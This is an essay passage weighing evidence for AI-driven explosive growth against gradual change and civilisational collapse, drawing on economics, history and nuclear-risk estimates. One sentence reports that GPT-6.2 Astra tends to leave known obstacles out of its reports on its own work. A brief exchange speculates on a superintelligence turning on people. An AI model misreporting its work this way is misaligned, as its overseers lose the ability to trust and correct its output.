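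OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. Zvi notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that it is the first model with that rating that the company has released to the public. In OpenAI's safety framework, the rating means roughly that the model is worth as much to each researcher as a capable mid-career engineer would have been in 2024. Consistent with this, 27 of 28 researchers in an internal survey preferred the latest internal model to the help of such an engineer equipped with a 2024 model. That is a large gain for the researchers, but a model that assists them is not improving AI on its own.

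A better test is whether models are improving faster as a result. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Epoch AI's estimate for leading models since late 2024 is 14 points a year. That difference is small compared with the elevenfold growth in agents' working time per researcher between May and October. But most of the period measured for OpenAI's models came before that growth, and new methods take time to reach a finished model, so a larger effect could still appear.

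One skill the loop needs is knowing which experiment to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill separately from programming. On eight new AI research problems, the model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a fixed coding agent carried them out on a single chip. At least two of 24 recruited experts attempted each problem under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it reached comparable scores with less than half the computing. An attempt cost $282 on average for the model and $9,123 for a human expert.

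This matters for the research equation because a researcher who wastes fewer experiments makes more progress with the same chips. The models' recent gain is mostly in speed. Their efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' chosen solutions for originality. Most combined or adjusted published methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. Neither did the human experts' solutions. Forty hours of computing on one chip may be too little for invention to improve the results. The tasks were also unusually well defined. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the two models they tested became about half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

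TasteVal provides the problem, so it does not test whether a model can choose a good one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and human researchers reach an estimated 77 per cent.

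Agents have also struggled with whole open-ended projects. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes agents that took on two questions from unpublished AI papers, and the papers' authors rejected both results. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents can produce work that looks finished but contains mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. GPT-6.2 Astra is also more likely than its predecessor to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work, according to the OpenAI document that Zvi reviews. If AI systems build on each other's findings without people checking them, they will base later research on earlier hidden mistakes.

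AI has gone much further in mathematics. Zvi mentions that work with Claude led in November 2026 to a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Lean is a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so a system searching for a proof can test each attempt at little expense. AI research has no equivalent of Lean. A promising idea may need a costly training run to test, and an idea that succeeds on a small model can fail on a large one. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that machines can do original research where checking is slow and expensive.

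### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to use such evidence to measure the strength of the loop. In their model, the loop sustains itself if each additional point on the Epoch index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15 per cent. From what AI engineers report about their own work, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. The loop is therefore too weak to sustain itself at present, but they think it has been getting stronger.

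That estimate leaves out improvements in the choice of experiments, which Jaffe and Sherburn add. If the trend in TasteVal holds for research at a leading laboratory, each index point also makes experiments about 15 per cent more productive, and the combined loop sustains itself over most of the plausible range. But this assumes that AI directs every experiment and that no money goes to human researchers, whereas the laboratory described in OpenAI's report still depends on them. If people still take a third of the research budget, the result holds only for the more optimistic half of the range, and it fails altogether once experiments take more than about 30 per cent of spending.

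The futurist and novelist Naam calculates in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply a factor of only about 1.7. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system will train a more powerful successor with no human involved by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. He points out that most AI research is unglamorous engineering, and that Anthropic's models have learned to make a small training program 52 times as fast, while a person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Even if Clark is right, runaway growth would require each successor to make the next one sufficiently easier to build.

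The companies hold most of the data that would narrow this disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software is becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. OpenAI has begun to measure that share in its two 2026 reports, mainly by asking researchers whose idea each advance was.

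## The case for gradual change

A gradualist can accept that AI systems will soon do much of AI research. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* argues that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff. The dispute is mostly about what happens after a better model is released and how much of the economy better models can speed up.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as normal technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they think that it will change society through the same slow steps as earlier technologies, and that people and institutions will decide how to use it. The word misleads many readers, but they put AI in a class with electricity and the internet, and Narayanan has since compared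 its scale to that of the industrial revolution.

New technology changes society in steps that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and application turns them into products. Adoption is the choice to use a product, and the product's spread through society can require new routines, new kinds of firm and new laws. If invention becomes ten times faster, the later steps need not speed up as much.

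AI takes longer to put to use wherever mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software allows more driving and more driving yields better data, but this took over two decades because every round put people at risk. A sepsis-detection tool from the software company Epic did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the company's tests it had partly relied on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

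In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, reports that nearly a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before they answer, fewer than 1 per cent of its users used them on a given day. Use has certainly grown since then, but these figures still illustrate the gap between having a tool and reorganising work around it, which took factories decades with electricity.

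Programmers have taken their use of AI further than most workers. In AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote from July, Narayanan splits their work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone can answer for. AI agents shorten the writing, which was perhaps a third of the work before. He also reports that over about two years the accuracy of leading models rose sharply, while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. If an agent always succeeds on the same 70 per cent of tasks, a firm can give it those tasks, but if it fails unpredictably 30 per cent of the time on any task, someone has to check everything it does.

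Narayanan and Kapoor have changed parts of their position. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. By July 2026 Narayanan was calling it achievable in the lab, and he now says that the framework holds "unless and until" such a discontinuity arrives. The two concede that they are more likely to be wrong if it does. He still doubts that it would put everyone out of work, since testing a new drug often takes thousands of patients and ten to fifteen years, no matter how capable its designer is. They also used to attribute the feeling that AI is spreading fast to a cognitive bias. They now think the feeling has a real cause, because new abilities reach everyone at once and people constantly have to decide whether to use them, even if they mostly decide not to. They still deny that people are adopting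 AI at an unprecedented speed.

Slow adoption does not protect against misuse, as Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say. A hacker can benefit from a new model without first making the kind of procedural changes a hospital would need.

### Bottlenecks and weak links

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and AI makes 80 of them instant but leaves the other 20 unchanged. The same people can then finish five projects in the time one used to take, but no more, however much AI improves at its part. Most of that gain comes from the first tenfold speedup in AI's part, which cuts the project to 28 hours and raises output to 3.6 times its original level. A hundredfold speedup cuts the project to 20.8 hours and raises output to 4.8 times its original level. If coding was a third of software work, as Narayanan estimates, instant coding would raise output by at most half.

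Economists call the remaining tasks weak links. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026) summarises an argument from American history by the Stanford growth economist Charles Jones. Income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electrification, the combustion engine, antibiotics and the internet. The computer on an ordinary desk now has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user's productivity has not risen in proportion. Without all those inventions, growth might have fallen below 2 per cent.

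Growth of 2 per cent a year would multiply income nearly eightfold between 2000 and 2103, whereas Morris's index has to rise about five and a half times to reach 5,000 points over the same period. Gradualists can therefore accept the size of the change he forecasts. They disagree with the claim that AI will make growth explode, and with any timetable that depends on it.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a formula for what happens when some tasks become free and limitless:

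gain in output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here, s is the share of GDP now spent on those tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how readily people replace a product that has become more expensive with one that has become cheaper. If σ is 0.5 and one product halves in price relative to another, people use only about 41 per cent more of it relative to the other, so its share of spending falls. Whenever σ is below 1, every task is essential, because no amount of the others can make up for its absence.

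| Share of GDP that becomes free | Output if σ = 0.3 | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 33% (half of all labour) | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| 80% | 2 times | 5 times | 125 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value, automating all the work that people could do at a computer, about a third of GDP, raises output by less than a fifth. The gain is this small partly because the formula treats the displaced workers as idle. If they all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, output would rise by about 48 per cent. Even that gain would happen only once, so it would not amount to explosive growth.

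The table also shows that the results are sensitive to σ. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for substitution between capital and labour, from an economy in which machines could not do most of what people do. The case for gradual change depends almost entirely on whether the same value will hold for machines that can.

In their full model, automation spreads to more tasks over time. They find that if no more tasks had been automated after 1950, American business would have lost 87 per cent of its later growth in productivity (output from given amounts of labour and capital). Machines get better at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people do, so growth comes from handing more tasks to machines. Better machines also help produce the ideas that allow further automation.

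If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in the model are 13 per cent above their old trend in 2060, and growth reaches 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If machines in every industry start improving as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite around 2060, a mathematical singularity, unless some essential tasks always need people.

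These numbers are uncertain because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over, a step they call heroic. Jones's slides from May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), already show faster growth in the computer-industry case. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) gives the figure for that case in 2040 as 13 per cent. Jones sums up his position as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" His model was built to show how weak links restrain growth, but its fastest case allows an explosion about fifty years after Morris published his forecast.

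### Growth that levels off

Some gradualists rely on a more general pattern, in which growth starts fast, meets a limit and flattens into an S-curve. The usual formula is

dx/dt = r × x × (1 − x/M)

where r is the initial growth rate and M is the ceiling. While x is a tiny fraction of M, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. At half the ceiling, the percentage growth rate has fallen by half, and near the ceiling it approaches zero.

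In 2002 Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts trends in business and technology, fitted growth curves to lists of history's turning points. He preferred an S-curve on which the pace of change peaked around the end of the twentieth century and the next great turning point would come in the 2030s. But the forecast depends on which events are listed, and if the AI systems of 2026 count as a turning point, it came earlier than his curve predicted.

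In *Growth* (2019), Vaclav Smil, who studies energy and technology, examines bacteria, trees, engines, cities and empires, and finds that growth which looks exponential at first nearly always levels off. Travel speeds, for example, rose enormously in the first half of the twentieth century, but passenger jets cruise at about the same speed today as they did in the late 1950s. Smil objects to treating the progress of computer chips as typical, because most of the technologies that feed, house and move people improve by a few per cent a year.

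In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), the economist Robert Gordon describes how Americans went from carrying water to turning on taps, from horses to jets, and from farms to cities, mostly between 1870 and 1970. He argues that these changes can happen only once. American output per hour grew by about 2.8 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by about 1.6 per cent a year from 1970 to 2014, and Gordon forecast 1.2 per cent for 2015 to 2040.

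Smil and Gordon are surely right that any one technology runs into limits, but forecasters can't tell how high an S-curve's ceiling is from its early growth. For example, if two quantities start at 1 and initially grow at 5 per cent a year, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000, they will stand at 6.9 and 7.3 after forty years, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. After 120 years they will stand at 80 and 288. A forecaster can therefore know that AI must level off without knowing whether it will do so just above human ability or far beyond it.

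Ceilings also apply to particular technologies, so total growth can continue if new technologies take over from old ones. Airliners stopped getting faster just as computers began to improve. Morris's own history includes hard ceilings that farming and industry eventually broke through. Gordon's impressive list covers only past inventions. He can show that running water won't be introduced a second time, but not that nothing as important will follow it.

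### Whether the bottlenecks last

One objection to the arithmetic is that the 20 per cent won't stay at 20 per cent. When AI makes most tasks cheap, the remaining ones become the scarce part of production. Jones himself points out that these weak links earn high returns, which attract investors who want to automate them.

Growth then depends on how fast the human share of work shrinks. If a fifth of the work still needs people, the ceiling on output is five times the old level. If that share halves every decade, the ceiling doubles every decade, which allows growth of about 7 per cent a year. If it halves every three years, the ceiling rises by 26 per cent a year, close to what economists call explosive. But if the share stops falling at 5 per cent, output stops growing at twenty times the old level. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a recent model with the same property, in which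 runaway growth is possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that society would leave lasting bottlenecks in place, because governments would have to keep restrictive rules for a long time, in many places at once, while forgoing enormous gains. Even so, they gave explosive growth by 2100 only about even odds if AI came close to automating everything. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, believing that automation will come sooner than Jones supposes. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between the two camps to their beliefs about bottlenecks.

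Gradualists can answer that more money cannot shorten some delays, such as a five-year follow-up of patients. Other tasks may stay human because people want a human to do them. Jones and Tonetti mention helping someone with dementia through a confused night and running a kindergarten. Jones thinks growth will accelerate only once the vast majority of weak links are gone.

This answer works better for GDP than for Morris's forecast, which concerns energy and machines as well as income. A shortage of kindergarten teachers does not stop people from building solar panels. The weak links for energy are in mining, manufacturing, construction and permitting, and robots might remove several of them.

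Weak links imply that huge physical changes can have little effect on GDP. Computing power grew 100-million-fold while the economy kept growing at 2 per cent a year. Rich countries spend only several per cent of GDP on energy, so by the same formula free energy would add only modestly to measured output, even if people used ten times as much of it. Jones's numbers suggest that income will rise slowly, but they give little reason to rule out a fast rise in energy capture.

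### Sceptical predictions that 2026 overtook

The case for gradual change is about how fast AI is deployed, so in principle no advance in AI's abilities would refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone doubt their argument. But gradualists have often also made predictions about what AI cannot do, and several of these have turned out to be wrong.

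The 2025 essay called AI's effect on real software engineering hard to measure but apparently modest. A year later, Narayanan described a profession in which agents do much of the coding. The belief that self-improvement was nowhere in sight also lasted less than a year. In July 2026 he told an audience that, with a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics, language models seemed "nowhere close" to the great eureka moments of science, in which someone finds a surprising link between distant problems.

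The exceptions soon stopped being narrow. In September, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, by showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Credit for the method is disputed, which matters for judging whether a machine had the idea. But in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, open since 1991, and with it two other central conjectures about waves and geometry. In November, as Zvi mentions, work with Claude led to the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

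Narayanan's explanation that AI advances fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, has held up better than his prediction. In 2025 he and Kapoor also predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting elections and similar events. This is a harder test, since nobody can check such forecasts in advance. They admit that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human failings, so even if AI did outperform the teams, that might not settle whether the prediction was wrong.

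Enthusiasts have also made mistakes. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans was only part of the job. The evidence on translators is mixed. Narayanan said in 2026 that their employment had stayed roughly stable, but his 2025 essay with Kapoor listed them among the few occupations with substantial losses.

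Each new AI ability removes some tasks from the 20 per cent that are hard to automate. The rest won't necessarily follow at the same rate, but a gradualist who estimated the human share of work from what AI could do in 2024 should now lower that estimate.

### The economy in late 2026

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether information can replace ordinary inputs, and proposed looking for explosive growth in economic statistics. In one of his simulations, the number of workers stays constant, capital becomes 10 per cent more productive every year, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and information capital is 1.25. Because σ is above 1, people spend a growing share of their money on the input that keeps getting cheaper, and growth accelerates even though the pace of innovation does not change. If σ were below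 1, the inputs that improve slowly would limit growth.

An economy approaching a singularity should show certain changes beforehand. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* follows Nordhaus's indicators, which include faster productivity growth, a rising share of income for capital, more capital per unit of output and a rising share for information capital. Nordhaus concluded that the Singularity was not near. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes that four of his six predictions had the wrong sign in the data.

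The signs are more mixed today. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had grown 2.1 per cent in a year, at the low end of the range of growth rates over the past two years. That is well above Gordon's 1.2 per cent but roughly the average since the Second World War. According to Jones's slides, information technology's share of the economy has stayed between about 3 and 4.5 per cent since 1985 because prices fell as fast as use grew.

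Capital's share of income, however, is moving the way Nordhaus's model requires. Jones and Tonetti put it at 33 per cent in 2000 and 42 per cent in 2023. The International Business Times reported in December 2026 that pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, so 2026 is likely to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. AI may be one cause, but labour's share began to fall before useful AI agents existed, and higher profits from market power would produce the same shift.

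The most striking figure is GDP growth, which reached an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter. The annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted all year, but the economy grew by only about 1.1 per cent in those three months. Quarters with annual rates above 4 per cent were not rare before AI. Axios attributed the latest upward revision to consumer spending and to business investment driven by the AI build-out. A new data centre counts towards GDP when a company builds it, whether or not its models ever make anyone more productive.

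Most economists do not expect a sharp break from past growth. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the typical economist expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year, and by about 3.5 per cent a year by the late 2040s even if AI advanced rapidly. Estimates of AI's effect over the next decade vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that estimates 0.7 points. Acemoglu's figure is too small to notice in the national accounts, and it would take years to distinguish a 0.7-point increase from an ordinary period of strong growth.

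Present productivity figures are compatible with both gradual change and explosive growth. *AI normal technology* (2025) reports that firms needed years to redesign their work around earlier general-purpose technologies. If the same is true of AI, weak productivity now could still be followed by large gains. Explosive growth would also start small. Suppose AI produced 0.1 per cent of GDP and its output doubled every year. It would add 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year and 0.8 in the fourth. Normal fluctuations could hide those increases, but not the 6.4 points it would add in the seventh.

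Growth statistics could begin to show fairly soon whether the faster or the slower predictions are more accurate. By 2030 growth is above 6 per cent in Jones and Tonetti's computer-industry case and little more than 2 per cent in their historical one. If growth follows the historical case, it will take much longer to learn whether every task will eventually be automated. In that version of the model, an economy that eventually automates everything and one that never automates the last 3 per cent of tasks look the same for the next 75 years.

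## The case for collapse and the claim that no middle course exists

Morris doubts that the world has enough time for gradual change. In his account of history, a society that reaches the limits of its way of getting energy seldom stays there for long before it either finds a new way or falls back.

### Hard ceilings

Morris calls such a limit a hard ceiling, a level of development that societies cannot pass without a new source of energy or a new kind of organisation. In one of his two main cases, the Roman Empire reached about 43 points in the first century AD, and Western development then fell by more than a third over six centuries. In the other, Song China reached almost the same score around 1100, and Eastern development fell by almost a sixth between 1200 and 1400.

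The scores match largely because the two societies had similarly large cities and used similar amounts of energy. Rome and the Song capital, Kaifeng, each had about a million people, which is worth 9 points. Nearly all the other points come from energy use, at roughly 30,000 kilocalories per person per day. An economy that runs on crops, animals and firewood gets its energy from land, so the land within reach limits how much energy it can use. Song ironmasters already burned coal, but nobody had yet turned its heat into motion. Europe got past this limit in the late eighteenth century, after Atlantic trade had given it the use of land on another continent and as steam engines were beginning to do mechanical work.

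The evidence that a ceiling existed is better than the evidence that hitting it causes a collapse. In The Daily Beast, Morris listed five great collapses, three in the West (after 1200 BC, AD 100 and AD 1300) and two in the East (after AD 100 and AD 1200). Three began well below the ceiling of 43 points.

Some of the falls are also small compared with the likely errors. In *Plagues and Socioeconomic Collapse*, Morris (2017) allows for errors of up to 10 per cent in his scores. If the Eastern score were 10 per cent too high for 1200 and 10 per cent too low for 1400, the decline would disappear. The same errors would still leave a Western decline of about a fifth after Rome. Morris puts the fall between 1300 and 1000 BC at only 8 per cent, though the burnt palaces and the loss of writing in Greece leave little doubt that there was a disaster.

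### The five forces and nuclear weapons

Morris finds the same five forces in every great collapse: mass migration, state failure, famine, epidemic disease and climate change. These forces worsen one another. In China, Jurchen and Mongol invasions were already lowering development before the Black Death. Migrants from the steppes then helped spread the plague across Eurasia, so Morris thinks historians cannot really separate the effects of migration and disease.

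The Black Death killed between a third and a half of the people in China, the Middle East and Europe. But it hardly touched Japan, India, sub-Saharan Africa or the Americas, and the world now has about seventeen times as many people as in 1346. People somewhere always kept farming, making tools and preserving books. Morris's account of growth relies on this continuity, because in his account only one society has to succeed.

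A nuclear war might leave no such society. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in the journal Nature Food that smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world, and that a war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people. Scientists dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, but even if the estimate were five times too high, more than a billion people would starve.

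Nuclear weapons also pose a problem for Morris's explanation of history, which gives geography far more weight than individuals. He told Parry (2013) that it is hard to find any one person's decision that really changed the big story before nuclear weapons appeared in the twentieth century. If one leader can now destroy civilization within hours, the slow causes that shaped the last fifteen thousand years are a poor guide to the odds of collapse.

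He ranks nuclear war as the greatest threat to humanity, ahead of climate change. He told 80,000 Hours that this is because every major shift in wealth and power has come with massive violence, and he projects another such shift as the East catches up with the West. But "every" is too strong, since the break-up of the Soviet Union was a major shift in power and caused far less bloodshed than the world wars.

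### The argument against a middle course

Morris expects demand for energy to keep rising as the population grows and poorer countries get richer. He argues that fossil fuels cannot meet that demand safely, because burning them heats the planet and the supply is finite. A world that keeps relying on them faces shortages, migration and conflicts over resources, and some of the countries involved have nuclear weapons. It may avoid disaster in any particular year, but the risks accumulate the longer it waits. Eventually, he argues, it must either develop a new source of energy or collapse.

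In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that people could dismiss out of hand a future in which everything stays more or less the same. He compared it to *The Jetsons*, a cartoon about a typical 1960s American family with a flying car. As a boy he had noticed that the crew of *Star Trek* had the same social hierarchy as a Los Angeles television studio. These comparisons are a good objection to forecasts of vast new powers and unchanged people, but not to forecasts of slow growth. A world with mostly solar power, 2 per cent growth and people who live to ninety would differ a good deal from the present without being a Singularity.

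The premise about demand is weaker than it was in 2010. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the world's population would rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then slowly decline. It put the chance of a peak within this century at 80 per cent. Energy use per person can also level off, and in the United States it has fallen. If all 10.3 billion people used as much energy as Europeans do now, the world would need about twice its present supply, which would take an enormous but finite amount of building.

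AI could keep demand rising, since data centres and robots can keep increasing in number after the population stops growing. But the argument would then be circular, because it would rely on the transformation it is meant to prove unavoidable.

The premise about fossil fuels has held up better. The UN Environment Programme estimated in 2025 that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100. Morris infers that the world needs a revolution in energy capture, but replacing fossil fuels does not require multiplying the energy available to each person. Ember, an energy research group, found that growth in solar and wind more than covered the growth in world electricity demand in the first half of 2025. Electricity is only about a fifth of final energy use, so most of the replacement is still to come. Even so, any clean source able to power a Singularity could also power a plateau,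 which would need far less energy.

### How risk accumulates

Suppose the chance of a worldwide catastrophe is 1 per cent a year. The chance of avoiding it for fifty years is 0.99 multiplied by itself fifty times, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that it happens is about 40 per cent. In general, with a yearly risk p, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n years is

1 − (1 − p)^n

At 1 per cent a year, this reaches 63 per cent after a century and more than 99 per cent after five centuries.

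The formula assumes that the yearly risk never changes. Suppose instead that it is 1 per cent for ten years, half a per cent for the next ten, and keeps halving every decade. The cumulative risk is then about 18 per cent after fifty years and barely rises after that. If the yearly risk starts at 1 per cent but doubles every decade, the cumulative risk after fifty years is 96 per cent. A plateau can therefore last if people keep making it safer. Treaties, better warning systems and fewer weapons on alert are all ways to do that without a revolution in energy.

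The argument is much stronger over centuries than over decades. If Morris means that no society can stay on a dangerous plateau for five hundred years, he is probably right, but we can infer very little from that about 2060.

The same arithmetic applies to a world racing towards a Singularity, unless the Singularity makes it safer. Morris suspects that it might. He told 80,000 Hours that he found it hard to think of anything machines would want to fight people for. Wiblin, the interviewer, answered that European settlers took nearly all the land in what became the United States once they had better weapons, and that machines doing all the productive work would gain little from trading with humans. Morris himself doubted that any rule against harming people would bind a superintelligence, so the Singularity might replace the existing yearly risk with a new one.

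The past is weak evidence about the size of the risk. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the world would have had a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one. At a tenth of a per cent a year, the chance would have been 93 per cent. Seventy-seven years without nuclear war therefore favour the lower figure by only two to one.

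### Warheads and expert estimates

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Morris took some comfort from a 90 per cent cut in nuclear warheads since the 1980s, but warned that there were probably still enough to fight the Second World War in a single day. The size of the cut depends on which warheads are counted. In his 2017 chapter, Morris put it at 95 per cent for active warheads, but nearer 80 per cent if old ones awaiting dismantlement are included.

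The cuts in usable weapons have stopped. In *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Kristensen and Korda estimate that nine states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. That total is still falling from its peak of about 70,000 in 1986, but the number in military stockpiles rose by about 130 in a year, to 9,745. According to SIPRI, 2,100 to 2,200 warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert. L'Orient Today's *Monitor sees 'concerning' rise in deployed nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that the number ready for use rose significantly in 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

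An extra 130 warheads make little difference to how bad a war would be. The change of direction matters more, because a plateau is safe only if the yearly risk keeps falling. In a press release for its yearbook, SIPRI (2026) says the risks of miscalculation and escalation are rising.

Few people have tried to estimate the total risk of catastrophe. For *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, how likely a catastrophe was to kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median specialist gave it a 20 per cent chance by 2100, and the median superforecaster 9 per cent. If the risk is the same every year, these forecasts imply about 0.3 and 0.1 per cent a year, or 13 and 6 per cent over fifty years. For human extinction by 2100,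 the medians were 6 and 1 per cent.

In a 2024 survey by the same institute, specialists estimated a 5 per cent chance that a nuclear catastrophe would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. Superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent.

All of these estimates imply yearly risks well below the 1 per cent in the example. Nightfall should be less likely still, since a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity and leave most societies standing. But the estimates are probably out of date on AI. In the 2022 tournament behind Karger's study, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. People who expected so little of AI may also have underrated its dangers. The specialists and superforecasters argued for months and hardly changed their estimates, so the gap between the two groups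 is hard to interpret.

Morris is gloomier than these forecasters. In the 2010 book he calls the odds bad, but he suspects that people will still be holding off Nightfall in the middle of the century. His reason, given in 2023, was that humanity has been pretty good at solving its problems, at least in the long run. That record is some evidence, but it is skewed towards success, because a complete failure would have left no historians to record it.

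### Whether stagnation is still possible

Stagnation remains possible. Before about 1770, the Western score in Morris's own index rose on average by only about 1 per cent per seventy-year lifetime.

Modern societies could also stagnate. In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Jones showed that if people produce the ideas and the population keeps shrinking, living standards eventually level off. AI systems doing research could make up for the missing people, and after the mathematics of 2026 a general halt in discovery looks unlikely. But growth in energy capture could plausibly stop, given the American record. AI could keep progressing quickly for a long time while energy use stays flat, a possibility that Morris's choice between Singularity and Nightfall excludes.

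His best reply would be that a society that has levelled off can last only until a growing competitor reaches it. Japan's population stayed near 30 million from the 1720s to the 1840s, in a country that was mostly at peace and unusually literate. Then in 1853 American warships arrived and forced it to open its ports, and within decades it was industrialising. For the whole world to level off today, the United States, China and every other contender would have to stop growing at about the same time and not start again. Shrinking populations might bring that about without anyone's agreement, but a race to build better AI pushes countries to keep growing.

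## Does past growth point to a singularity?

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, published a formula in the journal Science that gave an infinite world population on 13 November 2026. The exact day was a joke, as it was von Foerster's birthday, but the formula fitted two thousand years of population estimates and continued to fit for more than thirty years after publication. If a curve like this describes past growth, the twentieth-century spike in Morris's scores was the steep part of a very old trend. Otherwise, the spike was a new event that needs its own explanation.

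### The doomsday equation

The three fitted their curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

In 1960 there were 66.87 years left. Raised to the power 0.99, that is about 64, and 179 billion divided by 64 is 2.8 billion. In 2025 only 1.87 years were left, and the formula gives 96 billion.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
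|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

With an exponent so close to 1, population doubles roughly every time the remaining years halve. The three calculated that Napoleon, using the figures of his day, could have predicted the final date to within 30 years. They reasoned that animals in a limited space compete, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. But people, they argued, can communicate and form groups, so a larger population might cope better with nature than a small one. They therefore did not expect food to be the problem. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) quotes their warning that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death".

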